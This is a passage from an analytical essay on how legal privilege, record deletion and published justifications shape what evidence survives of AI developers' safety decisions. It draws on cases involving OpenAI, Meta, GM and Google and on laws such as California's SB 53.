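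The study doesn't show how often this happens or how many later breaches it causes. It relies on people's accounts of their work, and an investigator who resents taking orders from lawyers may exaggerate. But lawyers and insurers described these practices too, and the lawyers had little reason to make themselves look obstructive. The study remains the best direct evidence that efforts to protect a candid document can stop anyone from writing it. A developer whose model breaks into another company's network is likely to call the same kinds of law firm and may get the same advice.

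### OpenAI's deleted datasets

A company can also waive, or lose, its privilege, usually by showing a privileged document to an outsider. Using legal advice as part of a defense can also waive privilege, because a company may not quote the helpful parts of its lawyers' advice and hide the rest.

OpenAI's copyright dispute tested both ideas. Much like the question about the threshold, the question was why a company did something. In 2018 an employee downloaded books from Library Genesis, and OpenAI made them into two datasets for training GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It deleted the datasets in mid-2022, and in 2024 its lawyers told the authors that it had done so "due to their non-use".

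At a deposition in January 2025, an OpenAI lawyer testified that legal counsel had been involved in the decision, and the company's outside lawyers blocked further questions. In June, OpenAI tried to withdraw the two 2024 letters and replace them with versions that left out the phrase about non-use. By July it was saying that all its reasons for the deletion were privileged. The authors argued that OpenAI could not give a reason and then claim privilege over all its reasons.

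Magistrate Judge Wang agreed in November 2025 and found that OpenAI had waived privilege. Sterne Kessler's *Privilege Preserved* notes that the order covered all of OpenAI's 2022 communications about the reasons for the deletion and required its in-house lawyers to testify. A great deal of money depended on this, because US copyright law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for willful infringement but lets a judge reduce them to $200 if the infringer acted in good faith. For 10,000 books, the totals would be $1.5 billion and $2 million.

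District Judge Sidney Stein said at a hearing that OpenAI's changes of position were "not a good look", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026). Three weeks later, however, he reversed the order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Stein, 2026). He held that OpenAI had not waived privilege by saying that the datasets were unused, because that statement revealed no legal advice. He also held that OpenAI had not put its state of mind in dispute merely by denying that it infringed willfully.

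Under the ruling, however, OpenAI had to give up the defense that it believed in good faith that its conduct was lawful. Stein still allowed it to present facts against the accusation of willfulness, but not testimony that its employees thought they were obeying the law. The judge also said OpenAI's lawyers had improperly stopped the witness from answering questions about nonprivileged facts related to the deletion.

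In the case of the threshold memo, then, the company could keep its lawyers' files private while telling the hospital that it changed the rule because of noise. If it also said that its managers honestly believed the change was legal, it would probably have to disclose what the lawyers had told them. A developer relying on a good-faith exception in a safety law could face the same choice.

### Meta's research on teenagers

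Privilege also doesn't cover communications that a client uses to commit or hide a crime or fraud. The opponent doesn't have to prove the crime, but in federal court in New York, as Stein explained, it must show probable cause to believe that the communication furthered the wrongdoing and that someone intended it to. The argument can fail if the communication came too late to further the crime. In the OpenAI case, Wang found that messages about deleting the books came after the alleged crime of downloading them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) rejected a similar argument in another case against Meta because the document came after the alleged crime was complete.

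A dispute over Meta's research is closer to AI safety. The District of Columbia sued Meta in 2023, alleging that it broke consumer protection law. Meta handed over four sets of messages between its researchers, then demanded them back because they described lawyers' advice. Judge Yvonne Williams of D.C. Superior Court described the messages in *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. Lawyers had advised removing findings that showed Meta knew about teenage users' vulnerability, because government investigators could use them. They had also tried to block or redesign research on mental health harms because of lawsuits against the company. One set of messages concerned a presentation on harmful content the researchers had planned to give Meta's executives.

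In October 2025 Judge Williams of the D.C. Superior Court ruled that Meta could not withhold the messages. Meta was already facing related lawsuits when it received its lawyers' advice, and Williams found probable cause to believe that it had used the advice to obscure its liability, which counted as misconduct under the crime-fraud exception. Williams stressed that the court had not decided whether Meta did anything wrong. Williams also rejected the District's argument that Meta had waived privilege when an executive publicly denied burying research, because the executive had not disclosed any legal advice. Meta said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

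Williams refused to reconsider in January 2026 (MLex, *DC judge requires Meta to turn over clawed-back documents to AG*, 2026). Within days, two California courts reached the opposite conclusion about the same four documents. Field's *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (2026) reported the federal ruling, and the *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which the business groups U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice filed in support of Meta, quotes both rulings. The federal judge had sworn statements from the employees, which Williams had declined to consider, and found no sign that Meta had destroyed the earlier versions. The state judge in Los Angeles held that a lawyer may confidentially advise a company on what to research, how to describe the results and whether to publish them, as long as nobody destroys the evidence or conceals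 it in litigation.

Meta asked the District's highest court to keep the documents confidential. The court refused in July 2026, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026), because such an order requires a record that "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the finding of fraud. That test is very hard to meet, so other judges can't conclude from the refusal that Williams was right.

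In May 2026 the federal judge in California ordered Meta to produce the original version of a disputed slide deck, but held that lawyers' messages urging changes to it were privileged, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026). The California approach seems better to me as a matter of law, and it at least preserves the text that people had already written. But it leaves a serious problem for safety, since research that a lawyer blocks produces no findings to preserve.

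If a court treated the threshold memo the same way, the hospital would get Monday's draft, which names the rival, and Tuesday's, which doesn't. The hospital would not get the lawyer's message suggesting the change, but a jury could guess at it.

### In-house lawyers in Europe

US privilege treats a company's own lawyers much like outside ones, but European competition law does not. In 2003 European Commission officials searched the British offices of Akzo Nobel, a Dutch chemical company, and its subsidiary Akcros. They copied two emails between Akcros's general manager and an in-house lawyer who belonged to the Dutch bar. In *Akzo Nobel v. Commission* (2010), the EU's Court of Justice held that privilege did not cover the emails. It reasoned that a lawyer who depends on the client for a salary is less independent than an outside lawyer, regardless of the professional rules that bind them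 both.

The ruling covers only competition investigations by the Commission. Lawsuits in national courts follow each country's own rules. The ruling did not address Commission investigations of AI developers under the EU's AI Act, but its reasoning about independence could easily extend to them.

In an earlier case, the Court had also required the outside lawyer to be qualified to practice in Europe. If the threshold decision became part of a competition investigation, the manager's question to a general counsel in San Francisco could lack protection on both grounds, although a US court would treat it as privileged.

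### Conversations with AI assistants

The manager might ask a chatbot before asking a lawyer. No US court had decided whether privilege could cover that conversation until 2026, when a court ruled on it in the prosecution of Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning he was a target of the investigation, Heppner used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defenses. The FBI found about 31 documents recording these exchanges when it searched his home.

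Rakoff (2026), in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, held that prosecutors could read documents Heppner had prepared using Claude. The documents were not privileged, because Claude is not a lawyer and the privacy policy Heppner had accepted let Anthropic disclose conversations to third parties, including regulators. Sending them to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. They were also not work product, because he had prepared them without his lawyers' direction. Rakoff suggested that privilege might have applied if a lawyer had told Heppner to use Claude, since Claude might then have functioned like an expert assisting the lawyer.

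Courts in civil cases have been more protective. In Warner's case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan refused to make Warner hand over records of using ChatGPT to prepare the lawsuit. A party loses work-product protection by disclosing material to an opponent, or in a way likely to reach one, and the judge considered ChatGPT a tool, not a person. A federal court in Colorado took a similar view in March, though it ordered the claimant to name the AI tool. *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes two state rulings from June that agree. The company in the Texas case had lawyers, so the protection isn't only for people representing themselves. In New York, the judge blocked a subpoena asking OpenAI for a litigant's whole account.

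Protection is not automatic even in these courts. A federal court in Florida ruled in October 2026 that a defendant could not protect all its AI conversations as a group, according to Crowell (2026), a law firm that tracks such cases. The defendant had to show that it had prepared each document in anticipation of litigation.

The protective rulings don't help the manager much, because they concern people preparing for lawsuits and the manager was preparing for a product launch. They wouldn't protect a log in which the manager asks an assistant to make the noise argument sound stronger. Using a secure company version of the assistant would fix the confidentiality problem Heppner had, but Sidley's *Generative AI and Privilege* (2026) warns that confidentiality alone doesn't make a discussion privileged. The same applies to staff at an AI developer who use their own company's model.

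### Confidential advice and shared findings

The traditional case for privilege is that people tell their lawyers the truth only if it stays confidential, and that lawyers need the truth to keep clients within the law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice quote the Supreme Court's warning in Upjohn that an uncertain privilege "is little better than no privilege at all". They argue that if advice on reducing legal risk can count as misconduct, companies will stop asking for it.

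This is a good argument for protecting the manager's question about the promise to customers. Without privilege, the manager might not ask, and the company might break the promise without realizing it. The hospital loses little, because if the manager had never asked, there would be no question to use as evidence. The company might ask anyway, since breaking the law by accident is expensive. Nobody can easily measure how many such questions are asked only because of privilege.

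The argument is much weaker for the rest of the memo. The company needed to explain the noise and the choice of an expert panel to run its business, so it had reason to write those parts with or without privilege. The Capital One ruling applies roughly this distinction. A defender of broader privilege could reply that without it, the company would still have written something, but not the line about the rival. The evidence on chilling effects suggests this is sometimes true.

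But privilege protects that line by restricting who can read it, which limits how useful the finding is for safety. The company can share privileged advice with employees who need it for their work, but the more widely it circulates a memo, the more the memo looks like an ordinary business document. Giving a privileged memo to an outside evaluator such as METR would normally waive the privilege. Most federal appeals courts also reject selective waiver, the idea that a company can show a document to a regulator and still withhold it from everyone else. If the company volunteered its privileged memo to the FTC, it could therefore have to give it to the hospital too.

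Sharing a document is less likely to forfeit work-product protection than attorney-client privilege. A company could probably show an investigation report to an evaluator who had promised confidentiality and keep the protection, because the evaluator isn't its opponent in a lawsuit. A regulator investigating the company often counts as an opponent, so sharing the report with it could forfeit the protection. Shareholders can sometimes overcome both protections. In 2014 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld an order that Walmart give a shareholder privileged documents about an internal bribery investigation, because the shareholder had shown good cause.

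A company that keeps the memo privileged also can't use it in its defense. It can't show a jury the passages in which managers weighed the risks carefully while withholding, as legal advice, the passages about the rival. If it intentionally discloses the favorable passages, a judge can order it to disclose related ones that the jury ought in fairness to see with them.

The manager could put the legal question in a separate message to the general counsel and write the threshold memo for colleagues, assuming the hospital will read it too. That would protect the legal advice and let the company circulate the test scores, the objection and the plan for a bigger test. The rival's launch would still be a problem. The manager could mention it fairly safely in the message to the lawyer, but the people handling the next release would probably never see it there.

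## What happens when a company deliberately writes little down?

Privilege can fail, so the simplest way to keep the line about the rival from the hospital's lawyers is never to write it. A company can keep few written records in several ways, most of them legal.

The manager could cut the threshold memo to two sentences, saying that an expert panel has replaced the 20% limit and has cleared the model. No general rule requires a US company to write down its reasons, but a memo that short would help it in court about as little as Boeing's minutes helped its directors. Management could also make it policy to write "timing considerations" instead of mentioning the rival's launch, or to settle the matter by phone, as a nervous manager might do anyway. Or it could set its chat system to delete every message after 30 days, which saves storage and leaves less for an intruder to steal.

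If the engineer thinks the hospital may sue and deletes the message about not losing to the rival for that reason, US lawyers call this spoliation, and a judge can penalize the company for it. Knowingly destroying a record to obstruct a federal investigation is also a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison. The same deletion can therefore be legal or illegal, depending on when and why it happened.

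### When deletion has to stop

Suppose the company drops its threshold on March 1. The engineer's message from that day disappears automatically on March 31. On June 10 the company learns that an attacker has used the model against a hospital. It broke no duty to the hospital by losing the March message. But a message from May 20 still exists, and the company has until June 19 to turn off automatic deletion.

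The duty to preserve evidence begins when a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable. In its official note to Federal Rule 37(e), reprinted in EDRM's *Rule 37*, the drafting committee advises judges to consider how far the company was on notice that a lawsuit was likely and that the information would be relevant to it. The committee also cautions against hindsight, because early warnings often reveal little about the lawsuit that eventually follows. A general worry that powerful models attract lawsuits would probably not trigger the duty, because otherwise AI developers could never delete anything.

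To claim work-product protection for a document, a company has to say that it expected a lawsuit when it prepared the document. The hospital's lawyers can then argue that the duty to preserve evidence began no later than that date. If the company claimed the protection for its March memo, it would have trouble explaining why it let the March chats disappear.

Other laws, or the company's own policies, may require it to keep certain records. The committee noted that breaking such a requirement doesn't by itself prove that the company broke its duty to preserve evidence for a particular lawsuit. A developer that promised in its safety framework to keep all test records, and then lost some, would have broken the promise but might face no penalty under Rule 37(e).

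### Penalties for lost messages

If the May 20 message disappears on June 19, the judge first asks whether the company took reasonable steps to save it. The committee did not expect perfection, and it told judges to consider the cost of preservation, events outside the company's control, such as a flood in the computer room, and the company's experience with litigation. A large AI developer won't be able to plead inexperience. If the lawyers can get the message from another source, such as the recipient's phone, the judge should impose no further measures.

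If the message cannot be recovered, the judge might remedy the harm to the hospital's case by stopping the company from using certain evidence or by letting both sides tell the jury about the loss. The judge may not bar all the company's evidence on its main defense.

A court can presume that the lost message was bad for the company only if it finds that the company meant to keep it out of the lawsuit. Lawyers call this presumption an adverse inference, and Allman (2024) describes the required intent as "specific intent". Before December 2015, several federal appeals courts had allowed an adverse inference for negligence, according to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the journal Judicature. The committee rejected that approach because a message lost through carelessness could have favored either side.

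The stricter standard applies only to electronic records. If the evaluator loses a paper notebook, the older case law still applies, and some courts may penalize the company for negligence alone.

This gives a company wide latitude to keep few records. A 30-day deletion policy adopted years before any dispute will rarely look like an attempt to hide evidence from a particular hospital.

### General Motors' ignition switch

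General Motors (GM) shows what can happen when staff write guardedly for years. The ignition switch in its Chevrolet Cobalt and several related models turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a bump in the road could move the key from "run" to "accessory" while the car was moving. This stalled the engine, cut the power steering and power brakes, and could keep the airbags from deploying in a crash. In 2014 GM recalled about 2.19 million of these cars in the United States. Automotive Fleet's *GM Resolves NHTSA Oversight* (2017) reports a toll of 124 deaths and 275 injuries.

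GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. His team interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected over 41 million documents. In *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, Valukas (2014) told a Senate subcommittee that engineers had known about the stalls from the start of production. The engineers who investigated the stalls in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that turning the key to "accessory" also disabled the airbags, so engineers treated the stalls as an inconvenience to customers. GM's committees therefore debated whether a fix was worth the money.

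In December 2005 GM sent its dealers a bulletin about the switch. The first draft warned that the cars could "stall", but GM's product investigators removed the word (CNNMoney, *GM deleted references to engines stalling*, 2014). The manager who drafted the bulletin told Valukas that GM generally avoided this "hot" word because it might suggest that the cars needed a recall. Dealers instead read that a driver might "inadvertently turn off the ignition". This was true and identified the cause, but a mechanic could read it without realizing that the car could lose power on a highway.

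The most damaging omission was a much smaller one, a new part number. In 2006 the engineer who had approved the weak switch approved a stronger one but kept the old number. GM's investigators later noticed that the crash data changed sharply with the 2008 models. They could not explain this, because the parts records listed the same switch for every model year. The engineer told them that the switch had never changed. In 2013 an expert working for a family suing GM took two switches apart and saw that they were different. GM took another ten months to order the recall.

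Information that was written down also failed to reach the people who needed it. A 2007 police report linked the position of the ignition switch to a crash in which the airbags did not deploy. GM had the report in its files, but the lawyers and engineers working on such crashes did not learn of it until 2014. The employee GM asked in 2007 to track the airbag failures received none of the earlier work on stalling. A 2009 presentation to one of GM's chief executives about the stalls covered only warranty costs, not airbags, accidents or deaths.

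### The word list and the missing notes

The *Consent Order* (2014) published by the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), includes some of GM's training slides from January 2008 as an exhibit. The slides told engineers to "write smart" and listed nearly 70 words and phrases to avoid. Some were jokes or exaggerations that engineers don't need, such as "rolling sarcophagus" and "Hindenburg", but the list also included "safety", "defect", "dangerous", "serious" and "problem". Engineers were to write "issue" instead of "problem", and "does not perform to design" instead of "defect".

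GM's trainers used a 1999 memo by a safety manager at another carmaker, DaimlerChrysler, to show the danger of careless writing. The regulator wanted a survey to find out why some vehicles were slipping from park into reverse. The manager noted a "significant risk" that the survey would support "a hypothesis we have long ignored", and lawyers later used the memo against the company at trial. The memo is a rare written example of the reasoning that Wendy Wagner attributed to chemical companies, in which not knowing seems safer than finding out.

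Many GM employees took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want them to. According to Valukas's report, no witness could name a lawyer who had told staff not to take notes, no lawyer reported saying so, and the investigators found no document containing such an instruction. Staff had passed the belief on to one another for years. GM's committees also rarely kept minutes, so even with 41 million documents, Valukas often could not work out who had sat on a committee or what it had considered.

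Confusion about responsibility made this worse. According to ABA Journal's *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency at GM?*, a GM lawyer asked a vice president to be the "champion" of the airbag investigation. The vice president thought this meant clearing obstacles and finding resources for the team, and retired before the team solved the problem.

### What the regulator ordered

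US carmakers must notify the regulator within five working days of deciding that a vehicle has a safety defect. GM's recall team met on December 17, 2013, but did not agree to report the switch, and did not meet again until January 31. When it announced the settlement, NHTSA (2014) complained that GM's training had discouraged words that engineers need. The complaint is fair, because the five-day deadline starts when a company decides that a problem is a "defect" that affects "safety".

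In the consent order, GM admitted that it had reported the defect late and agreed to pay $35 million, or about $16 per car. The law allowed a penalty of $7,000 per vehicle, which would have come to more than $15 billion for the whole recall, but it capped the total for a related series of violations at $35 million. In a separate settlement in 2015, GM paid $900 million to end a federal criminal investigation.

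The order also required GM to retrain employees in documentation, encourage them to discuss defects and their consequences, and expressly disavow statements in the slides that diluted the safety message. GM could no longer postpone a recall meeting on the grounds that nobody had found the exact cause or a remedy. For a year, it had to give the regulator a monthly list of every safety issue under consideration in cars already on the road. The order lasted three years, but the duties on training, recall meetings and protecting employees who report concerns had no end date. The order did not specifically require GM's committees to keep minutes.

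It is unclear how much guarded writing contributed to the deaths. The 2008 word list can't explain mistakes that engineers made in 2004, and the police report shows that GM's staff also failed to read what they had. The unchanged part number did more harm than any word list because it misled investigators for years. The lack of notes probably lengthened the delay, since each new group had to start again, but nobody can say by how many months.

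GM was paying Valukas's law firm, and not everyone accepted his report. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, said the report had found no conspiracy and no evidence that any employee traded off safety against cost, according to DBusiness' *GM Receives ‘Brutally Tough’ and ‘Deeply Troubling’ Report*. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, called the report a corporate defense against criminal charges and said Valukas had left out material showing that senior managers regarded stalling as a safety defect. If that is right, GM's main failure was that it was unwilling to act on what it knew. The missing minutes make the disagreement harder to settle.

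### Google's disappearing chats

In 2008, while facing several legal and regulatory inquiries, Google asked employees to think twice before writing about sensitive subjects and set its internal chat to delete many messages after 24 hours unless someone turned the history on. A training course called "Communicate with Care" taught employees to avoid certain competition-law terms. It also advised them to address sensitive emails to a lawyer, mark them as privileged and ask for advice whether or not they needed it.

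Epic Games, the maker of the video game Fortnite, sued Google in August 2020 over its control of Android's app store. Google told the relevant employees to preserve evidence but let each of them decide whether to save a chat. Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in Epic Games v. Google* reproduces Google's defense that it had taken reasonable steps and had already handed over a huge number of emails and other documents. Google also said nobody had explained why the chats would contain anything different.

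An employee who uses chat to avoid leaving a permanent record is likely to write something different there than in emails. After a hearing on the chats, Judge James Donato found that Google had willfully failed to preserve relevant business communications. At the trial in late 2023, he told the jurors that they could, but did not have to, assume that the deleted chats would have hurt Google. The jury found unanimously for Epic.

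Judge Donato of the US District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in *Order re Google's Renewed Motion for Judgment as Matter of Law* (2024) that the trial had produced "even more troubling evidence". Employees, including the chief executive, had wrongly claimed privilege to keep messages secret, and staff at Google widely understood that they should discuss sensitive topics where nothing would be preserved.

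Two other federal judges considered the same habits in the US government's competition cases and imposed no penalty for them. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. He was taken aback by how hard Google had tried to avoid a paper trail, but thought sanctions would not change his decision. He warned that a company that leaves its employees to preserve evidence "does so at its own peril". In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled largely against Google over its advertising technology. She wrote that its conduct "may well be sanctionable", but she had already found it liable on the surviving evidence.

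Much of this difference comes from who decided each case. Donato had a jury, which needed an instruction on how to treat the missing chats. Mehta and Brinkema decided the facts themselves and already had enough evidence to rule against Google. The jury in Epic's case also had other evidence, including 45 witnesses and more than 300 documents, so it might have reached the same verdict without the instruction.

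The results are mixed for a company thinking about copying Google. Google lost all three cases, and three judges publicly criticized it. But its deletions led to a specific penalty in only one case, and nobody knows what the deleted chats contained. If some of them would have led to a broader ruling or a harsher remedy, Google may have gained more than it lost by deleting them.

### Message retention at AI developers

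Since 2023, Google has saved chats by default, and employees under a litigation hold can't turn the history off. Google DeepMind is part of Google, but none of the three cases was about AI safety decisions, and the rulings don't show that DeepMind's researchers used disappearing chats to discuss such decisions.

Little is public about how other AI developers keep or delete internal messages on safety. OpenAI's copyright litigation shows that some candid Slack messages about deleting pirated books survived for years. They don't show how managers discuss releasing a model, or whether they use Slack to do it.

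A developer that relies on disappearing messages can now less easily claim that it misunderstood its duties. In January 2024 the FTC and the US Justice Department updated the standard language in their preservation letters and document demands to cover workplace chat tools and disappearing messages.

### The case for short records

Defenders of guarded writing have a good point about precision. GM's trainers compared comments from employees who drove company cars. One reported that the wipers ran for 3–4 seconds and then quit for the next 7–8 minutes, which helps somebody fix a car in a way that "Unbelievable engineering screw up" does not. Similarly, "broke and separated 10 mm" gives an engineer more information than "failed". The slides also included an instruction to make sure that somebody addressed and closed out every risk staff identified, which is better advice than most of the word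 list.

Careless wording, such as the engineer's chat message about the rival, can also mislead a jury. Viscusi's mock jurors penalized companies for doing analysis that courts say they should do, so a defense lawyer has some reason to worry about how a jury will read a frank memo.

Cost is a weaker reason to write little down than it used to be. Storing text is cheap, but a company also has to search what it stores and pay lawyers to check it for privilege. If 2,000 employees each send 50 messages on 250 working days, they produce 25 million messages a year. A lawyer who reads 60 messages an hour would need more than 4,000 hours to check just 1% of them. AI can now do much of the searching, as Anthropic showed when it scanned 481 million transcripts, but a lawyer still has to answer for any privileged message the company discloses by mistake.

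These are good arguments for brief and careful records, but the threshold memo could be both and still be honest. The manager might write, "Two runs scored 24% and 18%, too noisy for a fixed limit. A better test would take two months and miss the launch, so we asked a panel." The next release team would then know both reasons. The version about "timing considerations" isn't much shorter, and its readers would have to guess one of the reasons.

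### What leaves with the staff

If managers discuss the rival only by phone, the company depends on the people who took part to remember what was said. Suppose two people know the full story and each has a 20% chance of leaving in any year. Each then has a 51% chance of still being there after three years (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If they decide independently, the chance that both have left is 24% after three years and 45% after five.

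People often leave together, because a dispute or reorganization can remove a whole group at once. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, in May 2024 after both of its leaders resigned. In August of that year, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher there, estimated that the number of the company's staff working on the long-term safety of highly capable AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. OpenAI may have kept good records of their work, but if it didn't, the people best able to explain its earlier safety decisions now work elsewhere, some of them for competitors.

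The slides in which GM told engineers to avoid the word "problem" also describe a defect that GM blamed partly on staff turnover. The ceiling trim in some cars did not absorb enough energy to protect a passenger's head in a crash. GM had to repair about 67,000 vehicles in one case and 122,000 in another, at an estimated total cost of $10.9 million. Four changes of manager in four years had left engineers without proper mentoring. The work also had no standard written templates or regular design reviews, and GM's remedy was to introduce both. Similarly, if the AI developer has only the two-sentence memo, its next release team could give up the limit again without knowing that the first change was made partly because of a launch date.

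A thin record also makes it hard for an outside reviewer to judge the decision. An auditor who reads that the company released a model that had scored 24% needs to know whether the panel saw that score and accepted the risk or was never shown it. If the panel saw the score, the auditor should examine its reasoning and ask whether the 20% limit was sensible. If it didn't, the company needs to fix the way test results reach the people who approve releases. The two-sentence memo doesn't show which happened, so the auditor has to ask the panel's members, who may have left the company or forgotten.

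## Do published reasons match the reasons behind the decision?

If the panel's members can't say why they cleared the model, the auditor could read the company's public explanation, since large developers now have to publish some explanation when they change their safety rules. The invented company would publish its paragraph about noise. Everything in that paragraph is true, but the auditor couldn't learn from it whether the company would have kept its threshold if no rival had been about to launch.

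### What developers now have to explain

The California Legislature's AI safety law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), took effect in January 2026. It requires companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A company that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days.

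That leaves the company a lot of room. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, notes that the law does not define a material modification. Replacing a fixed limit with a panel would surely count, but a company that reinterprets an old clause could say it had modified nothing. A justification is also only an argument that the change is sound, and the company can write it after making the change. If the company drops its threshold on March 1, it has until March 31 to publish, which in the earlier example is also the day its chat system deletes the engineer's message about the rival.

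The company does not have to say who made the decision, which options they rejected or whether anyone objected, and it does not have to keep earlier drafts. It may black out trade secrets and security details in what it publishes if it describes what it removed and keeps the full text for five years. But that rule covers only text that reached the final document, so it does not apply if someone deleted the rival's name from Tuesday's draft.

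SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether a large developer is following its framework. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but careless statement could still break the law. Only the state attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. A company that breaks its own framework faces the same maximum penalty, with no good-faith exception.

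The law bars companies from retaliating against the evaluator, or other staff who assess these risks, for reporting a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports, and show the reports and the company's responses to directors and officers every quarter. This creates a written record of some dissent. But an objection that a test has too few tasks would probably not qualify, because a report has to concern a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law.

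The European Union asks for more, but mostly in private. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) is an optional way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, and Meta has refused. Signatories must attach a changelog to every update of their framework, describing "how and why" they changed it, and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. At least once a year after a model goes on the market, they must review whether they kept to the framework and give reasons for any departures, which California doesn't require.

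Signatories also agree to keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessments, in case the AI Office asks for them. But they don't have to compile this information until the request arrives, so a company could piece together its account of a March decision the following year. The Code itself warns against this for serious incidents, because the relevant information is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten by the time anybody looks, and the same is true of reasons. The public gets a summary at most, without sensitive commercial information. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission was due to gain the power to enforce the underlying rules in August 2026.

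New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amendments in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) copy California's 30-day justification, its ban on misleading statements and its good-faith exception almost word for word. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million after a first violation. A new office in the state's financial regulator can add reporting and publication requirements, so it might ask developers for rejected options or internal objections. For now, neither state nor the EU requires a developer to preserve or publish them.

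A developer may also be able to choose which document these duties apply to. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is also separate from its better-known Preparedness Framework, and it uses the law's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion. If the duties apply only to the compliance document, a company could change the promises in its better-known policy without California law requiring it to justify the change.

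### Honest explanations that are wrong

A manager can publish the wrong reason for a decision without lying. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

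The manager thought about the threshold for much longer than people think about which stockings to choose, and probably understands the decision better than they understand theirs. But the noise argument was available and respectable, and the manager may sincerely believe that it would have led to the same decision without the rival's launch. Nobody can test that belief, because nobody can rerun March without the launch.

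The people at a company who agree to a decision may also have different reasons for it. The chief executive might have agreed because of the launch, the head of testing because of the noise, and a third person because the other two agreed. The company will probably publish reasons that all of them can accept.

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) reviews research on how people think when they have to explain themselves. People who learned only after committing to a decision that they would have to justify it tended to look for arguments that they had been right. People who knew beforehand sometimes thought more carefully and considered more objections, but only under certain conditions. It helped if they didn't know the audience's views, and if the audience was well informed, had a legitimate reason to ask, and cared about accuracy and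 about how they had reached the decision. People who knew the audience's views often just moved toward them.

In one of the experiments behind this conclusion, Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger had students write down their thoughts on controversial subjects such as affirmative action. Some expected to defend their views to a stranger whose politics they didn't know. Among these students, those who had not yet stated a position wrote more balanced accounts, while those who had already stated one wrote more rigid, defensive accounts.

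SB 53 falls between these conditions. Managers know before they change a framework that they will have to publish something, which may make them look harder for weaknesses. But the company doesn't have to write the justification until afterwards, and it can easily guess how investors, critics and the attorney general will react. The research suggests that the company will then argue its case well but disclose few doubts. Most of the experiments involved students making quick judgments with little at stake, so they are weak evidence of how large the effect would be on executives with a product to launch.

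### The rule for government agencies

US courts have dealt with a similar problem in government for more than 80 years. In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), a utility company needed the Securities and Exchange Commission's approval to reorganize, and its managers had bought preferred shares while the plan was pending. The Commission refused to let them exchange these for shares in the new company, saying that earlier court decisions on managers' duties required it to refuse. The Supreme Court found that they did not. The Commission's lawyers also defended the order by citing the agency's own experience, but the Court refused to consider that argument because the Commission had not relied on it when it made the order.

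Courts judge an agency's decision on the reasons the agency gave when it acted, and its lawyers can't defend it later with better ones. Officials therefore have to think through their reasons before they act, and the people affected know which reasons they have to answer.

The Commission reconsidered and reached the same result, this time justifying it with its experience of reorganizations. In 1947 the Supreme Court upheld the new order. The managers lost their shares even though they had won the first case, so a rule against reasons given after the decision may improve the written reasons without changing the outcome. It also doesn't guarantee that those reasons are sincere.

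The Court faced that problem in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the commerce secretary, announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Ross gave this reason in writing at the time, and it was legally respectable.

The first set of documents the government gave the court supported this account. Ross later disclosed that the discussions had begun before the Justice Department's request, and the government handed over more than 12,000 more pages. Those pages showed that Ross had been interested in a citizenship question since soon after taking office. Commerce officials had looked for another agency to request the question, and the Justice Department did so only after they asked.

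A majority of the justices thought the evidence could have supported a citizenship question, but a different majority sent the decision back because its stated reason seemed "contrived". Chief Justice John Roberts, who was in both majorities, accepted that officials often have unstated reasons and that courts should not reject a decision merely because politics influenced it. He objected because the evidence about how Ross had reached the decision did not fit the explanation. The government dropped the question a few weeks later.

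Neither rule binds companies. A developer can publish one justification in March and give a jury a different one three years later, although the hospital's lawyers could point out the difference. The threshold memo would also probably pass the test in the census case, because the noise was a real concern and the company had not solicited a complaint about it. But the judges in that case could not have exposed the false reason from Ross's memo alone. They needed the emails and earlier requests, which are the kind of record that the AI laws let a developer discard.

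### How much a published reason reveals

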